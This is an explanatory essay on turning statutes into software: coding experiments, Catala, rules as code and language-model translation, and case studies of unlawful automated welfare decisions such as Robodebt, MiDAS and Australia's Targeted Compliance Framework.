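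A program obviously needs a definition of "hardship", which is open on purpose. Less obviously, a speed limit also needs interpretation before it can be coded. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, each working alone, were asked to write a program that would find speeding violations and issue mock tickets. They all had the same speed limits and the same speeds, recorded by a sensor in a car over an hour-long commute. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

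The difference comes from questions that never came up in manual enforcement. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so nobody had to define where one offence ends and the next begins. A sensor that takes a reading every second will produce 120 readings over the limit if a driver spends two minutes slightly above it. A program could count those as 120 offences, as one, or as none if it allows the few miles an hour of tolerance that most officers do. The recorded car crept over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit, and a program without tolerance would have fined the driver for that.

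The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and they had two weeks for the work, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had no legal training. The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law and gave another a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, so some of the spread in tickets must reflect the instructions. The extremes are also a poor guide to how far two typical programs would differ. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a numerical rule and exact data do not determine the output. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the programmers were asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a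 secret exception for herself.

The speed-limit study compared finished programs. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) examined how such choices arise by recording the screens and conversations of 15 teams as they worked and saving a copy of their code every thirty seconds. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that asks a member of the public some questions and then gives legal advice.

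Bankruptcy normally cancels a person's debts. The excerpt lists debts that survive it: debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans, unless repaying the loan would impose "undue hardship". After decades of interpreting that phrase, American courts still disagree about what it means. Most require the borrower to show that she could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. Others apply a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

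None of the nine teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as an ambiguous legal term. Six left it to the user to decide, in effect, whether repayment would be an undue hardship. Two copied a definition from disability law that applied to employers rather than debtors. One team left the exception out, so its program treated every student loan as one that bankruptcy could not cancel.

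All six law students saw the ambiguity. One refused to resolve it and had the program send borrowers to a lawyer. The other five believed a computer needs clear-cut rules, and the rules they wrote were stricter than the courts'. Several replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled loans for people above it. One program asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, but judges have allowed borrowers somewhat more than that, including television or a pet.

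The repayment judge could easily turn out harsh in the same way. A programmer who has to replace "hardship" with something in the database will look for a number, such as savings under $300. Code doesn't require a threshold that harsh, since $3,000 would be just as easy to program. Escher and colleagues raise the possibility that translating law into software generally makes it harsher, but they leave the question to future research, and five teams working on one phrase are not enough to settle it.

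### Why a lawyer on the team did not prevent errors

The bankruptcy excerpt is clear on one point. Courts all agree that each type of debt needs separate treatment, so a person with both child support arrears and a student loan needs advice on both. More surprisingly, only two of the 15 programs gave correct and complete advice to people with several debts. One came from the nine teams of computer scientists and the other from the six mixed teams.

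Most of the computer scientists thought the task was easy. They spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students, and several thought the statute was already more or less a program. Some concluded that a fraudster could escape his debts by enrolling in a course and taking out a student loan. One of them said this didn't seem right, but the pair decided it was what the text meant. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy, so their programs stopped asking questions as soon as a user mentioned it.

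In the mixed teams, the law students generally understood the statute when they talked about it, but errors arose as the teams turned it into code. Spoken instructions kept leading to mistakes, so most teams switched to a written outline or a flowchart. These often left out what should happen after a "yes", or ended the questions too early. In one flowchart, a user who reported a fraud debt got an answer about it and was never asked about child support or student loans. A flowchart that sends the night porter straight to "must repay" also ends the questions too early.

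The programmers then treated the outline as the final authority. When one law student noticed that the program jumped to the wrong question, his partner pointed to the outline and replied that "if there's a problem, the problem's with the questions", and they changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing because it looked like technical work. That left the testing to programmers who didn't know the right answers. Three types of debt can occur in only seven combinations, so a law student could have checked the program's advice on all seven in a few minutes.

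In the mixed team that succeeded, by contrast, the law student read court decisions aloud and kept returning to the meaning of the statute, while the programmer explained what each file of code did. By the end, the law student was writing instructions as explicit "if" and "else if" conditions, and the program built its advice from a separate piece for each debt.

Participants did not recognise the errors in their programs. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks record their program's output as the official outcome of a case. None of the six law students agreed to that, but four would have put the program on a public advice website, where people with several debts would have relied on wrong answers. Both computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners, including the one on the successful mixed team, refused to let their program decide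 cases. This suggests that discussion made them more cautious, though the evidence comes from only two people.

The participants were students or recent graduates who spent about three hours in total on a warm-up exercise and the task. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to a nonprofit's small project or a weekend programming contest, and warn against extending the results to firms with large budgets and years of experience, such as the maker of TurboTax. The comparison between team types is also weak, because with one success in six against one in nine, a lawyer might help considerably or make no difference. The results do show that having a lawyer on the team is not enough. An agency should therefore ask what the lawyer on its project does, and in particular whether she tests the finished program on cases whose answers she knows.

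### Who may choose the reading

Deciding that hardship excuses only the agency's victims is a policy decision, because it means the porter must pay. In most of the cases above, a programmer made such a decision, often without realising it. This also happens in real systems. Escher and colleagues recount that Colorado's benefits software once asked food-assistance applicants whether they were beggars, a word that appeared in none of the laws or official guidance behind the programme. At the conference where they presented the speed-limit experiment, Shay and her co-authors warned governments against leaving such coding to outside contractors. Because details that look minor can change the results a great deal, they wanted someone with rule-making authority to settle them, and they wanted the code open to inspection, Robohub reported.

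An official can do this without reading any code if the programmer brings her the cases where the possible readings give different results. A head of policy can decide whether the porter has to repay, give her reasons and sign the decision, but "Should the brackets go around A and K?" is a poor question for her. She can settle the other choices in the same way, such as whether a person who shares the blame for a $630 debt should pay $215 or $265, and whether a family with $400 in savings and two months of unpaid rent is in hardship. The programmer will not think of every such case. One way to find more is to have two people code the rule separately and look at where their programs give different results, as the 52 speeding programs did.

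Clerks also settle ambiguities without the authority to do so, but a programmer's reading applies to everyone at once. Writing the program also gives the agency a new opportunity to find gaps like the one in the Italian law, because they become apparent when somebody has to execute the text.

A signed specification can still be wrong. Coppola cites a case from New South Wales, Australia, where the law on counting votes was ambiguous. The official specification contained a prose explanation and an outline of the program that contradicted each other. The certified software followed the defective version and changed the result of a council election.

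The official's signature settles what the program does, but a court may later hold that the statute means something else. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous federal statute means, rather than defer to an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable. If a court adopts the broad reading of the repayment rule, every bill the program sent to people like the porter was unlawful, however carefully the agency chose the narrow one. When many people are affected and both readings are plausible, it is safer to ask the legislature to rewrite the sentence before the program goes into use.

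*When logic lays down the law* argues that laws that computers enforce should be as precise as a mathematical text, and that a legislature could even declare the algorithm or its code to be the official law. This would end disputes about whether the program matches the statute. But it would also make any programming error part of the law, so the porter could no longer argue that the program had misread the rule. Legislators would at least have to vote on where the brackets go, though perhaps few of them would read the code.

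## Keeping the code in step with the law

If the people who understand a statute cannot read the program that applies it, they have to take the programmer's word that the two match. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to write programs that a lawyer can compare with the law clause by clause. Someone also has to repeat the comparison whenever the law changes, and agencies in Australia and the United States have done serious harm by not doing so.

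### A statute as a logic program

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. The 1981 Act determines who is a British citizen, and they translated it into Prolog, a language whose programs consist of statements that one thing is true if others are. The Act's first rule already has that form. A person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time, a parent was a citizen or was settled in the country. To decide a case, Prolog starts from the conclusion that the person is a citizen and works backwards through the conditions.

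The next rule caused more trouble. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. If the parents turn up later and prove to be tourists, the program has to withdraw its conclusion, which standard logic does not allow. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) notes that the 1986 team recognised this as a major limitation. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) explains that programmers can express exceptions in Prolog, but often only through cumbersome workarounds. Each workaround makes the code look less like the statute, so it is harder for a lawyer to check. The 1986 team also worked from a diagram of how the conditions combine, so a checker had to verify two translations, from the Act to the diagram and from the diagram to the code. Large organisations never adopted the approach.

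### Catala puts the code beside the article

Catala is a programming language that computer scientists designed with lawyers, including Sarah Lawsky. They based it on default logic, which she recommends for statutes. The programmer copies an article of the law into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath. Suppose the legislature adopts the broad reading of the repayment rule, under which hardship excuses anyone, and splits the sentence into three articles. In Catala's 2021 syntax, the central part of the program would look roughly like this:

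```
Article 1. A person who was overpaid must repay the amount.

  scope Repayment:
    definition amount_due equals overpayment

Article 2. Article 1 does not apply if the agency caused the
error and the person could not have known of it.

  scope Repayment:
    exception definition amount_due
      under condition agency_caused_error and could_not_have_known
      consequence equals $0

Article 3. Article 1 does not apply if repayment would cause hardship.

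  scope Repayment:
    exception definition amount_due
      under condition hardship
      consequence equals $0
```

The word "exception" gives Articles 2 and 3 priority over Article 1. A lawyer who knows little else about the language can see that the code under Article 3 checks only for hardship, so it excuses the night porter who reported his pay rise late. To implement the narrow reading, the programmer would have to add "agency_caused_error" to that condition.

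The cleaner's file would stop this program with an error. She qualifies under both Article 2 and Article 3, and a Catala program stops when two exceptions apply and neither has priority. This happens even though both articles reduce her debt to $0, but priority would matter if Article 3 only halved the debt. She would then owe $315 if Article 3 took priority and nothing if Article 2 did. A lawyer has to decide which article takes priority, and the programmer then marks one as an exception to the other. In most languages, a programmer would write a chain of "if" statements, and the program would apply whichever article came first without reporting an error.

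Catala requires programmers to make a few other choices explicit. For example, it has no built-in notion of a year, so a programmer who reads "2 years" in a tax statute has to find out how many days the tax authority means. But it does not define hardship, which someone must still enter as a fact.

Merigoux and colleagues want a lawyer and a programmer to write the code together. They interviewed staff at a French administration where lawyers wrote a detailed specification in ordinary language and programmers turned it into code, often without looking at the statute again. The specification was so unclear that the programmers spent hours on the phone to the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited their number and quality. Programmers in the bankruptcy-code experiment also treated an outline as the final authority and got wrong answers.

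Working in pairs is slow. In four two-hour sessions, the Catala team and specialist tax lawyers coded about 15 percent of section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. One of the lawyers considered section 121 among the hardest in the tax code, so most law should be faster to code.

### What the method found in French law

The team then coded all of France's family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. The team compared its results with those of the government's online benefits simulator, and they matched. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its public source code and found an unrelated mistake. The simulator applied the income cap to families with one child in France's overseas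 territories, although article L755-12 exempts them. Its maintainers corrected the code after the team reported the mistake.

The comparison of results had missed this mistake because nobody had tried such a family. Coding article by article makes this kind of omission harder, since a programmer who has copied L755-12 into the file has to write something underneath it. The mistake was in a simulator that estimates families' benefits, which is less serious than a mistake in the system that pays them. According to *Experience report*, the Catala team has since set out to replicate CRISTAL, the system the French family-benefits agency uses to calculate housing benefit.

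It is less clear whether lawyers can check Catala code without help. Merigoux and colleagues reversed a "less than or equal" sign in part of the section 121 program and showed the code to 18 law graduates who had never programmed. After some reading and fifteen minutes of questions, seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction. For an agency, the result is more of a warning, because five people were willing to certify a program that would have got ordinary cases wrong. A few worked examples would have exposed the reversed sign faster than reading did.

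The team also proved mathematically that the core steps that turn Catala code into an ordinary program preserve its meaning. The proof doesn't cover how the pair translate the statute into Catala, so if they misread the statute, the program will reproduce their error.

### Official rules in machine-readable form

Some governments now issue a machine-readable version of a rule along with its text, so that agencies and companies don't each have to translate it themselves. This practice is called "rules as code", and ideally officials draft the two versions together. OpenFisca, the public library of tax and benefit rules behind the French simulator, is a well-known example. New South Wales published its Community Gaming Regulation 2020, which covers charity raffles and similar games, in both forms. So far, such projects have mostly produced calculators and questionnaires that tell people how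 the rules apply to them. They also let outsiders check the government's work, as the Catala team did.

Critics object that an official coded version of a law fixes one reading of it. If the government's code contains the narrow reading, the night porter has to argue against something that looks like the law itself, and a judge may hesitate to depart from it. *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, recommends treating such code as one interpretation of the law, which people can challenge in court. That seems right, and it answers much of the objection. An agency that automates a rule has to choose a reading anyway, and if it publishes the code, the porter's lawyer can at least find out which reading it chose.

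A program can also give more than one answer when the law is ambiguous or leaves an official discretion. Grimmelmann describes s(LAW), a language that supports this. For the porter, such a program could report that he is excused on one reading and must repay on the other. This would be useful to an examiner, but the agency must still decide whether to send the bill.

### Language models as translators

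Lawyers and programmers who can work in pairs are scarce, so agencies would like language models to translate the law into code. Researchers at Georgetown University tried this with American food-assistance and Medicaid rules in *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025). The models wrote better code when the prompt was detailed and the policy simple, and the researchers concluded that people still had to review the output. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme used a language model to turn the facts in short descriptions of taxpayers into Prolog, and an ordinary program to compute the tax. Researchers had earlier translated several sections of the tax code into Prolog by hand. Results improved greatly when the system had this translation and some similar worked cases.

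Language models have improved a great deal since then, so neither study is a good guide to a current model's error rate. An error rate measured on test cases can also mislead, because a translation that gets 98 cases in 100 right may still contain one line that is wrong for everyone it covers, such as every overseas family with one child.

A more capable model doesn't settle where the brackets go in the repayment rule either. If it picks one reading without mentioning the other, it makes policy, just as a programmer would. An agency can look for such choices by asking the model for twenty separate translations and running them all on the same files. If fourteen excuse the porter and six bill him, the head of policy needs to decide which result is correct. Agreement among all twenty is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty programmers, because copies of one model are likely to share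 mistakes.

### When "must" became "may"

Even a program that implements the law perfectly goes out of date when the law changes. In 2021, France still calculated income tax with about 80,000 lines of code, written in an in-house language from 1990, that only a handful of experts could audit. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes how the code's maintainers relied on workarounds to implement recent changes in tax law.

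In Australia, unemployed people must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks to receive a benefit. Since 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has recorded their failures as demerits. People who get five demerits in six months enter the "penalty zone" if their obligations are assessed as reasonable. There, the first failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs them two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The benefit is usually between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, which is below the estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

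The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how cancellation worked. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, they recorded the failure and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. This matched the law, under which the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed without an excuse.

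On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". Officials could now choose not to cancel the payments of someone who, for example, missed a morning appointment but came in later the same day. They therefore had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in each person's circumstances. But nobody changed the system or the officials' procedures. The computer went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, and officials never considered whether cancellation was appropriate.

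The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy and the system, stopped these cancellations on 4 July 2024. By then there had been 985, affecting 964 people, according to DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025). The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. Some of the 964 would probably have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, but nobody can tell which without going back to each case. An Aboriginal legal organisation quoted in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) said that 46 percent of those affected were Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

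### Why the checks failed

The department had drafted the amendment itself and believed it merely gave existing practice better legal support. Its policy team assumed the legal team knew how the automation worked, while the legal team assumed the policy team understood what the new wording implied. The legal team later said the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions. Services Australia noticed the change, and in April 2021 it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". The two agencies met within days, the department repeated that no processes would change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any record of its own analysis.

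Once the amendment was in force, several checks might have caught the error.

| Check | What staff examined | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| The department's software tests | Whether the system followed the business rules | Nobody had updated the business rules, so the system passed |
| The department's reviews and training | Mainly whether individual decisions were sound | They paid little attention to whether the software fitted the statute |
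| Services Australia's quality checks | Whether law and policy supported a decision | The checkers assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful |
| Services Australia's team for serious incidents | Cases where a customer suffered badly, looking for signs such as poor administration | A cancellation that followed the usual procedure looked like good administration |
| Case studies for the department | Examples of penalties, supplied on request | Services Australia would have chosen and judged them on the same assumption |

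All of these checks compared the system with somebody's understanding of the law, and that understanding was out of date. They could still find ordinary bugs. The department's assurance staff found defects that had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone too long. The correction they released in August 2023 then created a new defect, which affected another 73 people. (A later review by Deloitte found wider problems with the system.)

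The same amending Act also required the department's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards for people who use the automated services. The framework was meant partly to assure the quality of the technology, but the secretary put off issuing it. More than four years later it is still a draft, and the department held a public consultation on it in September 2026, according to DEWR.

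Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023, after 17 months, while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepts that it may not have been clear in September that the department should stop, but he thinks it knew enough by March. He wrote that the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers by carrying on.

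Even then, 45 more people lost their payments automatically. These cancellations came under a different provision, which applies to people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of a notice. The department did not pause that provision until 24 September 2024, because it had stopped only the one the lawyers were discussing and left similar ones running.

The department resumed cancellations under the four-week provision on 26 October 2026, over the objections of welfare groups, who said it had not shown that its processes were now lawful. Cancellations under the "may" provision are still paused. The department's secretary, Duggan, said in August that he expected them to resume in early 2027, once the safeguards were in place (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). The government has committed to involving humans in key decisions and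 to using discretion properly where the law requires it.

### A ruling that Washington State coded wrongly

Washington State's prison department made a mistake when it updated its program to follow a change in the law. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the department had to count the good-behaviour credit that prisoners earned in county jail before their transfer to prison. The programmers changed the calculation of release dates, but the new version gave too much credit to prisoners with sentence enhancements, which are extra time for aggravating facts such as carrying a gun. Good behaviour was not supposed to shorten that extra time.

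Over the next 13 years the department released up to 3,200 prisoners a median of 49 days too early. Prosecutors charged two of them over deaths that occurred while the two should still have been in prison. The family of a crime victim discovered the error in December 2012 by calculating a prisoner's release date by hand. The department scheduled a correction but postponed it 16 times, and Governor Jay Inslee announced the problem only in December 2015.

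The family's calculation was a better test than anything the department seems to have done in 2002. Anyone who had worked out the release date by hand for one sentence with an enhancement, and compared it with the program's date, would have found the error without reading any code.

### A procedure for the repayment judge

The agency should record the legal source, whether an article, a court ruling or an internal policy, for every piece of code that affects a decision. Catala programs place the legal text above the code, but in other languages a comment with the article number is enough. The agency should also be able to list the code that implements each article, and explain why any article has none. When the legislature amends an article, the agency can then find every affected line the same day.

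Old versions of both the law and the code have to remain available, marked with the dates when they applied. The agency overpaid the cleaner for seven months. If an amendment took effect in the fourth month, a lawyer must decide whether her debt is governed by the old rule, the new rule, or each for the months it was in force, and the program needs both versions to carry out that decision.

Each interpretation of the law needs an owner, a named official who signed it, recorded the reasons and has authority to stop the program if the interpretation becomes doubtful. In Australia, two teams in one department each relied on the other's understanding, and the agency that asked the right question accepted a reassurance. An owner would have had to answer that question in writing. The department and Services Australia have since agreed a protocol for what each must do when legislation changes, but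 a protocol between agencies does not settle which person signs.

Finally, the agency has to retest after every amendment, and rerunning the old tests is not enough. The Australian system would have passed every test written before April 2022, because the expected answers came from the old law. A lawyer should therefore revise the expected answers from the new text before the programmer changes the code. Suppose the legislature changes Article 1 so that the agency "may" require repayment. For a person with no excuse under Articles 2 and 3, the correct result changes from a bill for $630 to a referral to an official, so the old program fails that test. If the lawyer finds no case whose answer changes, she should have to explain in writing why the legislature amended the article. The programmer then reruns all the other cases, since a correction in one place can break something elsewhere, and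 looks for other articles that the program handles in the same way.

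## Checking what the program assumes about its input facts

Even if the agency codes the repayment rule correctly and keeps it up to date, the program can bill the wrong people, because it works from records made for another purpose. Suppose clerks enter "customer" in the database's "error source" field whenever an overpayment comes to light through something the customer sent in, but the programmer assumes the field names whoever caused the overpayment. The cleaner's overpayment came to light when she posted a new payslip, so the program treats a clerk's typing mistake as hers. A lawyer who compared the code with the statute would not find this error.

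Assumptions like this seldom appear in a specification. These are common ones:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the repayment judge |
|---|---|
| The figures cover the right period | The rule asks what she earned in March, and the record gives her earnings for the year |
| A missing value means "no" | The "children" field is empty because an old version of the form never asked |
| Two records belong to one person | The savings account belongs to another woman with the same name and birthday |
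| A deposit is income | The $600 in her account is her sister's half of the rent |
| Silence is an admission | She does not answer a letter sent to her old address, and the program records that she accepts the debt |

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a cook earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and is out of work for the other 13 fortnights of the year. During that time, she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by half of any fortnightly income above $150. She truthfully reports no income and receives the full $600.

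The tax office's record says that she earned $13,000 that year. A program that checks her benefit divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned $500 in every fortnight. It then calculates what she should have received:

600 − ½ × (500 − 150) = 425

The program concludes that the agency overpaid the cook by $175 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, so it raises a debt of $2,275, but she owes nothing. The tax record was accurate and the arithmetic was right, but the tax office needs a yearly total, while the benefit rule depends on the income for each fortnight. She also looks dishonest, because she reported nothing in fortnights when she seems to have earned $500.

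Testers could easily miss this error because averaging works for people with steady wages, and for people who claim all year and whose income varies between $150 and $1,350 a fortnight. Within that range, each extra dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so the total doesn't depend on which fortnight the dollar is earned in. The method goes wrong when people claim for only part of the year or when their income moves outside that range, as is the case for many people on benefits.

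### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used this method to pursue hundreds of thousands of people in a scheme known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the procedure. The Department of Human Services took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a period, and compared the result with what each person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. If she did not supply enough information, the department decided that she owed a specified sum and collected it from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

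Whoever claims a debt usually has to prove it, but the department started with an average that proved nothing about any particular fortnight and left the person to disprove the debt. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the financial year 2010–11. Somebody who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from an employer she had left five years earlier. If she couldn't find them, the department used the average. An expert who reported to the Commission explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that the method was especially unsuitable for students because their academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

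The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid. When the department recalculated debts from better information, it found that some people owed at least as much as it had already taken from them. But the department could not use the average to distinguish them from people like the cook.

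The Targeted Compliance Framework became unlawful when the statute changed, but Robodebt lacked a legal basis from the start. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the statute required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. A policy adviser warned that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation, but within weeks the proposal for Cabinet stated that it needed none. The Royal Commission found that the proposal avoided the problem by omitting averaging and falsely stating that the way the government assessed income would not change. It found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison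 has rejected the findings against him.

The government continued the scheme after numerous tribunal decisions had rejected averaging as proof of a debt. In the Commission's view, it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Complaints might have led officials to the error sooner, but the Commission found that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

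A class action led to a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two class members sought to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

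About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme's total cost to the government is above A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of greater losses. Some relatives can also claim if the debts contributed to a person's death. The last payments are due by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

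### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar averaging mistake and accused claimants of fraud because of it. In 2013 the agency introduced a $47 million system called MiDAS and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) explains that the program spread each claimant's quarterly earnings over the weeks of the quarter. A claimant who worked for seven of the 13 weeks and truthfully reported no earnings for the other six therefore appeared to have concealed six weeks' wages.

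Fraud requires an intentional falsehood, so a discrepancy alone does not prove it. To establish intent, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It was checking claims up to six years old, and people who had long since found work had no reason to log in. The agency did not write, email or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If a claimant did not reply, or answered "yes" to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded that she had committed fraud, without any official considering whether she had made a mistake.

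Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused more than 40,000 people in this way and demanded up to four times the original benefit plus interest. The agency had also transferred data badly from its old computer system, and MiDAS left out information from recent paper documents. Part of this account comes from a lawsuit by people accused of fraud, but the agency's own reviews confirm that the method was very unreliable.

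| Fraud findings reviewed | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone, first review | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| By computer alone, completed review (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer with some staff involvement, partial review (May 2017) | About 14,000 | About 44% |

The first and third rows come from the Associated Press (2017), and the second from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). People usually quote the 93 percent figure, but 85 percent is the better estimate because it covers about twice as many cases. Some of the wrongly accused people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The lower rate for cases with staff involvement suggests that staff stopped some false accusations, though the cases they handled may also have been different.

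The completed review covered only people who had not appealed, yet the agency had to reverse 85 percent of the findings that the computer had made alone. Failure to appeal was therefore very poor evidence of guilt, and the unanswered questionnaires were probably no better.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and in 2017 it agreed to have a person review every allegation to settle a federal lawsuit. It also began refunding $20.8 million. A class action against the agency produced a further $20 million only in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). In a separate suit, the courts dismissed the claims against state officials, and two of the contractors behind MiDAS settled for $120,000 and $60,000.

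### Matching records in Telangana

A program that draws on several databases must also identify which records belong to the same person. In the Indian state of Telangana, a system called Samagra Vedika combines records of pensions, land, electricity connections, ration cards and vehicles to check who is eligible for welfare. It matches them mainly by name, address and date of birth. But one office may write "Lakshmi" and another "Laxmi", so a program that accepts only exact matches will miss many true ones.

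Samagra Vedika uses entity resolution, which Amnesty International describes in three steps. The program first cleans the records and groups those that might match. Grouping is necessary because the state had more than 380 million records, and comparing every pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. Within each group, a learned model then estimates how likely each pair is to refer to the same person. Finally, the program merges the records it classifies as belonging to one person into a single profile.

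A very accurate matcher can still make many mistakes when it compares millions of pairs. Suppose a program compares each of a million pensioners with 50 possible car records, and wrongly matches only one pair in 10,000. It makes 50 million comparisons, so it links 5,000 pensioners to somebody else's car. If it also correctly identifies 20,000 pensioners who do own cars, then one in five of the people it lists as car owners has no car. A stricter matching threshold would reduce these false matches, but the program would miss more real owners.

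In January 2024 Al Jazeera reported that people in Telangana had lost benefits because the Samagra Vedika algorithm wrongly listed them as owning assets such as cars. The journalists, whom Gilman quotes, found that people removed from welfare rolls in India had to prove they were entitled to benefits, and that officials often believed the algorithm even after they had proved it. The reporting included testimony from dozens of people, which is enough to establish that the errors happened but not how common they were.

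Amnesty tried to audit the system but could not get access to the software. A private company, Posidex Technologies, owns the code, and public agencies have used this as a reason to refuse requests for information. The state government could estimate the error rate without the code by visiting 300 of the people it refused for owning a car and counting how many have one.

### What counts as income in South Africa

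South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with "insufficient means". The regulations say people meet this condition if they have no income or financial support, and set the threshold at R624 a month. They did not define "income", so the verification process determined what counted. The South African Social Security Agency checked with applicants' banks how much money had entered their accounts that month, and counted every deposit as income. A R650 deposit therefore put an applicant over the threshold even if it was a neighbour's loan for medicine or money she was holding for someone else.

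The agency also looked for applicants' names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. Names stayed on these lists after people had stopped working or studying. In 2021, researchers projected that the agency might be wrongly rejecting 35 percent of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million, because the unemployment data were one to two years old. The government accepted in court that the databases were unreliable, but argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date. The judge called this argument absurd.

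Two campaigning organisations challenged the rules. The government replied that no other method could verify income as reliably as bank records for such a large programme, and that a narrower definition of income would raise the cost by as much as R60 billion a year. In January 2025 the High Court of South Africa rejected these arguments in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). It held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular money that benefits the person and that they have a legal right to receive. The court declared both the bank checks and the database checks invalid.

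The judge also concluded that the government had kept using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. If he is right, better data alone would not have solved the problem, because the aim was wrong too. He still allowed the agency to ask applicants about gifts and other money they had received, since asking is harmless if the agency does not count all of it as income.

The court's definitions are harder to program than the agency's because a bank record contains a date, an amount and perhaps a reference, but does not show whether the applicant had a legal right to the money. The program could use bank records only to approve people, accepting applicants whose deposits come to less than R624 and asking the others what the money was for. Some people with cash wages would get a grant they should not have, but nobody would lose one because of a loan.

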